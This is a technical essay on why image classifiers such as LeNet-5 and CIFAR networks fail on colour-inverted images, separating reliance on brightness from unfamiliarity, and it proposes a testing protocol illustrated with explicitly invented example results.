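If a network uses intensity as evidence, its errors on negatives should match the reversed intensities. The negative of a white swan shows a dark bird, so a network that relies on brightness should often label it "crow". If negatives are merely unfamiliar, the errors should resemble those on other strange images. They might be scattered across labels or concentrated on a few that the network tends to give to anything unusual. LeNet-5 gave the labels 4 and 6 too often on negative digits, which could fit either explanation. Testing it on digits altered in other ways would show whether it overuses the same two labels there.

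Hosseini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with relabelled negatives, so it had to use polarity. It was slightly less accurate on regular photographs than a network trained only on those, and most of the additional errors went to the next label up, as expected if the network recognised the object but misjudged the polarity. The pattern of errors can therefore reveal reliance on polarity even in a network that is fairly accurate.

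Reliance should also affect regular images. A black swan in an ordinary photograph has the wrong brightness for a classifier that expects swans to be white, but nothing else about the photograph is strange. If a network labels black swans much less accurately than white ones, unfamiliarity with negatives can't be the reason. (Black swans may be rare in the training set, so they could be slightly unfamiliar too, but much less so than a whole scene in negative.)

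Comparing copies of a network trained from different random seeds gives weaker evidence. The copies should all lose about the same accuracy on negatives if brightness helps to classify the training images, and their losses should vary more if training doesn't determine how they treat negatives. But the copies share an architecture and an optimiser, which could make them all respond to unfamiliar images in the same way.

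### Weights that training never adjusted

Some failures have a more mechanical cause: weights that training never changed. The pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black in every training digit. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has a separate weight for each pixel, and the gradient for that weight is the pixel's value multiplied by an error signal. These border pixels are always 0, so the gradient is too, and the weight keeps its random starting value. Inversion changes the pixel to 1, which adds the random weight to the unit's input.

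*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, instead of using a single set. The training data don't constrain the weights on pixels that are always black, so these weights vary at random from one set to the next. Ordinarily trained networks are affected much less, because their weights usually start near zero and a penalty on large weights can shrink them further.

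Their fully connected networks were almost equally accurate on regular MNIST digits, scoring 98.5% with ordinary training and 98.2% with Bayesian averaging. When Gaussian noise was added to the images, which also brightens the border, accuracy was 70.6% with ordinary training and 43.2% with Bayesian averaging. The researchers confirmed that initial weights matter by training ordinary networks with initial weights ranging from very small to large. For most alterations, smaller initial weights gave better accuracy.

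A rough calculation shows when the effect is large enough to matter. Suppose a unit has n weights on always-black pixels, and these weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. Inversion then adds a random amount with standard deviation s√n to the unit's input. For 100 such pixels, this standard deviation is only 0.2 when s = 0.02, but it is 2 when s = 0.2, which could easily switch the unit on or off.

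The usual normalisation makes the problem less obvious. It turns black into −0.42, so the border weights receive a gradient, but it is the same for every border weight of a unit. Together these weights act as an extra bias of −0.42 times their sum. In an inverted image the border value is 2.82, so this contribution changes sign and grows more than sixfold in magnitude.

One can check for this cause by adding vW to each unit's bias and setting its border weights to zero, where v is the constant border value and W is the sum of the unit's border weights. This leaves the network's output unchanged for every image with a black border. If accuracy on negatives rises, the border weights caused some of the errors.

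Izmailov and colleagues extend the result to any fixed linear relation among the pixels of the training images, Σ c_j x_j = c_0. In a negative, the same sum equals Σ c_j − c_0, so inversion breaks the relation unless Σ c_j = 2c_0. A pixel that is always black has c_j = 1 and c_0 = 0, so inversion breaks its relation. Two pixels that always have equal values stay equal in the negative, so any untrained weights on their difference still have no effect.

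Convolutional filters avoid the simplest version of this problem, because the same weights cover the border and the digit. But most convolutional networks end in fully connected layers. A negative might activate a unit in an earlier layer that never responded to a training image, and the weights leading from that unit would have received no gradient. Kuo's result with LeNet-5 suggests that this isn't always important. Changing the signs of the network's first-layer weights fully restored its accuracy on negatives. The later layers then received their usual inputs, so the whole drop in accuracy must have come from the change of sign.

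### A shifted mean

Inversion reverses polarity and also adds a constant offset to the normalised input (2.4 standard deviations on MNIST). This offset shifts each filter's response in proportion to the sum of its weights. If the shift is negative enough, the rectifier outputs zero everywhere, and the filter's information is lost even though the image's outlines are intact.

Two of the alterations Izmailov and colleagues tested, brightness and fog, raise the average MNIST input by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. On both, one version of their Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, but an ensemble of ten ordinarily trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Ordinary convolutional networks can therefore tolerate a large shift in brightness when polarity stays the same, although a single network might do worse than an ensemble, and inversion causes a larger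 shift. The Bayesian network improved substantially on brightness and fog when the researchers discouraged filters whose weights had a large sum, which supports their explanation of the failure.

In a network with batch normalisation, re-estimating the stored means and variances on unlabelled negatives removes the offset. Suppose a first-layer filter has mean response m on regular images. Its response to an image is r, and its response to the negative is S + 2b − r, where S is the sum of the filter's weights and b is its bias. The new mean is then S + 2b − m, and subtracting it gives

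(S + 2b − r) − (S + 2b − m) = −(r − m).

The variance doesn't change, so apart from border effects the normalised response is the original one with its sign reversed. If accuracy recovers after this adjustment, the offset caused the drop, but if it stays low, reversed polarity is the more likely cause. Re-estimation can also help with other alterations, according to work by Schneider and colleagues cited in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021).

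For networks without batch normalisation, testing four versions of each normalised image z separates the effect of the change of sign from that of the shift in brightness. The versions are z, z + d, −z and −z + d, where d is the offset. In the informal replication described earlier, accuracy was much lower on −x than on 1 − x, so removing the offset could reduce accuracy.

### Labels that don't survive

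An inverted image may also no longer belong to its original class, as Hosseini and colleagues warned about ImageNet. ImageNet has separate classes for polar bears and American black bears, and the negative of a polar bear on snow shows a dark bear on dark ground. A network that labels it "American black bear" is marked wrong for an answer that some people would also give.

To check for this, researchers can ask people to label the negatives without seeing the originals, and let them answer "can't tell". They can then keep only the images whose negatives most people label correctly, and measure the network's accuracy on both versions of those images. Removing only the negatives of the other images would make the comparison unfair, because the originals of those images may also be unusually hard or easy.

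For vision-language models, the check has to cover the question as well as the image, both for colour inversion and for the control alterations. Turning a picture upside down, for example, can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

### Earlier exposure to negatives

Whether a network was trained on colour-inverted images matters mainly for interpreting high accuracy on them. If it was, that accuracy doesn't show that the network would have relied more on shape than on intensity without that training.

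Some standard training methods include inversion. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of augmentations. For each dataset, a search program proposed about 15,000 combinations of operations, trained a small network with each, and used accuracy on held-out validation images to improve its next proposals. The 16 available operations included full inversion and solarisation, which inverts only the pixels above a brightness threshold.

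The search often chose inversion for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, but almost never for CIFAR-10. One of the SVHN policies sheared an image with probability 0.9 and then inverted it with probability 0.8. Cubuk and colleagues explain that a house number's colour matters less than its contrast with the background. *Learning Optimal Data Augmentation Policies via Bayesian Optimization for Image Classification Tasks* (2019) used a different search method and also repeatedly selected inversion for SVHN.

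The results for CIFAR-10 suggest that learning to handle negatives brings little benefit on ordinary photographs. Brightness may carry some information about the CIFAR-10 classes, or handling negatives may take up capacity that would be more useful for something else. Either way, two networks trained with AutoAugment can have seen very different numbers of negatives during training, depending on the dataset.

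Solarisation is a more common augmentation than full inversion. RandAugment normally includes it, and so do some methods for training on unlabelled images, such as BYOL and DINO. Solarisation reverses the polarity of an edge when both sides are above the threshold, and a threshold of zero produces a full negative. Anyone testing a published model therefore needs to read its augmentation code, because a model described as "trained on ImageNet" may or may not have been trained on images with reversed polarity.

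Mintun and colleagues measured how much such indirect practice helps. In their first example, networks trained on shifted copies of a photograph laid over one another became better at classifying motion-blurred photographs, although none had trained on motion blur. Training with colour changes didn't help. The overlaid copies look rather like a blur, so the researchers suspected that the improvement came from their similarity to the test images.

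To measure similarity, they took a network trained with only standard augmentation and recorded its last hidden layer, written f̂(x) for image x. They represented an alteration t by its average effect on that layer,

f(t) = average over images of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)].

The distance between a set of training augmentations A and a test corruption is then

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄‖,

where f̄ is the average of f over samples of the corruption. The distance d is small if even one sampled augmentation closely resembles the corruption.

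They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and tested them on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Brightness was an exception, possibly because the measure doesn't easily capture a single statistic that varies so much between images. Inversion also changes brightness, so the measure may be less reliable there too.

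A network can learn to handle a corruption that is rare in its training data. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise (random extreme pixels) and motion blur. Error on images with impulse noise stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. If the same holds for inversion, a small proportion of inverted images in a huge web collection could prepare a model well for an inversion test.

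It isn't safe to assume so, because in the experiments with negative letters, a few of them made a network worse at negative digits. Mintun and colleagues applied their augmentations to images of every class, whereas those negatives were all letters. Film negatives and X-rays on the web also mostly show certain subjects, so they might teach a model what an X-ray looks like without helping it recognise the negative of a bus.

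If the training recipe is open, researchers can retrain the network without inversion and solarisation and compare the two versions. If the model is closed, they can test it on altered images that are rarer than ordinary negatives, such as photographs with reversed luminance but normal hues. A model that has learned to handle only ordinary negatives may fail on these, whereas a model that ignores polarity should still recognise them.

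### A protocol for testing a classifier

The most useful first step is to flip luminance and hue separately, as the earlier algebra allows. This gives four versions of each image:

| | Hue kept | Hue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance kept | Regular image | Colour flip |
| Luminance reversed | Luminance flip | Full negative |

The effect of luminance is the average drop in accuracy from moving down a column, and the effect of hue is the average drop from moving across a row. If reversing luminance lowers accuracy much more in one column than in the other, the two changes interact, and a single average would be misleading.

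Reducing the contrast of all four versions prevents the clipping that the partial flips can cause. With the usual luminance weights, pure blue needs the largest reduction. Moving every pixel value towards 0.5 until 39% of the contrast remains keeps pure blue and all other colours in range. Ordinary photographs contain few colours this extreme and usually need less reduction. The regular image must have the same reduced contrast as the others, because some of the networks that Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested were losing accuracy at that level.

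Greyscale images provide a baseline because they have no hue. If a network's accuracy drops as much from grey images to their negatives as it does from the top row of the table to the bottom row, hue isn't needed to explain the drop.

The harder requirement is a control that is as unfamiliar as inversion but keeps polarity. A tone curve that always gives lighter pixels higher values than darker ones keeps the lighter side of every edge lighter, but it cannot match inversion on MNIST. Inversion turns black into white, and a curve that did this without reversing the order of shades would have to turn every other shade white as well. Turning images upside down is a bigger change that keeps polarity, but it moves the parts of objects and can turn a 6 into a 9.

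It's also unclear how to tell whether two alterations are equally unfamiliar. Saxena and colleagues found that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide. Mild glass blur, which displaces pixels locally, lowered the vision-language models' scores on MMBench by 8.1 points, whereas severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Researchers should therefore use several controls and check whether the effect of inversion stands out from all of theirs.

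The choice of control can change the conclusion. On MMBench, inversion lowered accuracy about three times as much as swapping the colour channels, which suggests that reversed luminance is especially harmful. But turning the pictures upside down, which doesn't reverse luminance, lowered accuracy about as much as inversion did. By that comparison, inversion looks like one more unfamiliar presentation. Saxena and colleagues didn't set out to separate the two explanations, and their averages are consistent with either.

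The rest of the protocol concerns what to record:

- Train about ten copies with different seeds, and report the mean and the spread for every condition.
- Count the images that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because accuracy shows only the difference between the two.
- Make a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true label received each answer, for negatives and for each control.
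- Record the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its chosen label.
- Test people on the same images with the same list of labels, without telling them about the alterations.

Confidence is the weakest of these measures. Low confidence on negatives suggests unfamiliarity, but high confidence doesn't prove reliance on intensity, because networks can give confident answers to meaningless images. Confidence in wrong answers on negatives is more informative when compared with confidence in wrong answers on the controls.

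### A hypothetical set of results

Suppose researchers apply this protocol to a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, including swans, crows and ships. All the numbers here are invented. The network's scores are averages over ten copies, and every image has the same reduced contrast.

| Version | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 90% | 97% |
| Colour flip | 85% | 96% |
| Luminance flip | 62% | 93% |
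| Full negative | 55% | 91% |
| Grey | 87% | 96% |
| Grey negative | 60% | 93% |
| Upside down | 70% | 93% |
| Strong tone curve | 80% | 95% |

Reversing luminance lowers the network's accuracy by 28 points when hues are normal and by 30 when they are already reversed, an average of 29. Reversing hue lowers accuracy by 5 points when luminance is normal and by 7 when it is already reversed, an average of 6. Inverting grey images lowers accuracy by 27 points, so reversed luminance alone accounts for most of the 35-point loss on full negatives.

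Unfamiliarity could account for much of the drop in accuracy. Turning the photographs upside down lowers accuracy by 20 points and the tone curve lowers it by 10, although both keep polarity. The luminance flip lowers it by 8 points more than turning the photographs upside down does. If this difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across the ten copies, its standard error is about 1.3, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the random seeds. People lose 4 points on both the luminance flip and the upside-down photographs, so they don't find the luminance flip harder.

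The next step is to check the other possible causes of the drop in accuracy. The network is convolutional and has no inputs that are always constant. Re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics raises accuracy on full negatives from 55% to 59%, so the offset explains about 4 points of the drop. Leaving out photographs whose negatives most people label differently reduces the drop from 35 points to 33. The training recipe included neither inversion nor solarisation.

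The errors show where the network relies on brightness. It labels 45% of the negative swans as crows, but only 4% of the upside-down swans. People hardly ever make this mistake, because they can see the long neck. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers is 0.8 for negative swans and 0.5 for upside-down ones. For ships, the wrong labels and the network's confidence in them are much the same on negatives as on the controls.

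The results suggest that the network relies on brightness to recognise swans, while unfamiliarity is enough to explain its errors on ships. To confirm this about swans, the researchers could test the network on ordinary photographs of black swans. If the luminance flip had caused no more errors than the upside-down control, and the wrong labels for swans had been as varied as those for ships, they would have had no good reason to claim that the network relies on brightness.

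### Whether the two explanations are always distinct

Whether an image is unfamiliar to a network depends partly on the network's features. If a network uses only polarity-free features, such as the absolute responses of edge filters, an image and its negative produce the same features. The negative is then no more unfamiliar to the network than the original, even if the training set contained no negatives.

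The measure that Mintun and colleagues proposed makes this precise. If f̂(1 − x) = f̂(x) for every image, then f(t) is zero for inversion, exactly as it is for leaving the image alone. In a network with polarity-dependent features, inversion can be far from zero. (A value of zero doesn't prove invariance, because changes in different images can cancel in the average.)

Something similar may have happened in the researchers' own experiments. Their measure put impulse noise far from another kind of speckled noise, although the two are conceptually alike. They suggest this may be because one adds bright pixels and the other dark ones.

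Any network that loses accuracy on inverted images must depend on polarity, brightness or hue somewhere in its processing. Someone who attributes the loss to unfamiliarity can accept this and still deny that the network uses intensity as evidence for one label over another. The network's filters may respond to light strokes on a dark background only because all the strokes in training looked like that.

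On MNIST, unfamiliarity is the more accurate explanation for errors on inverted digits. Every uninverted digit is light on black, so polarity gives no information about which digit it is (P(label | polarity) = P(label)). A network trained on those images can't learn that one polarity favours a 3 over an 8. Polarity does differ between classes of German traffic signs, so a network can learn to use it as evidence there.

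The difference matters in practice only if the ordinary images include objects whose brightness is unusual for their class. A network that uses brightness as evidence for "swan" will make mistakes on black swans in ordinary photographs, which is a fault even if nobody shows it a negative. MNIST has no dark digits on a light background, so a network's dependence on polarity can be detected only by testing it on something like a negative.
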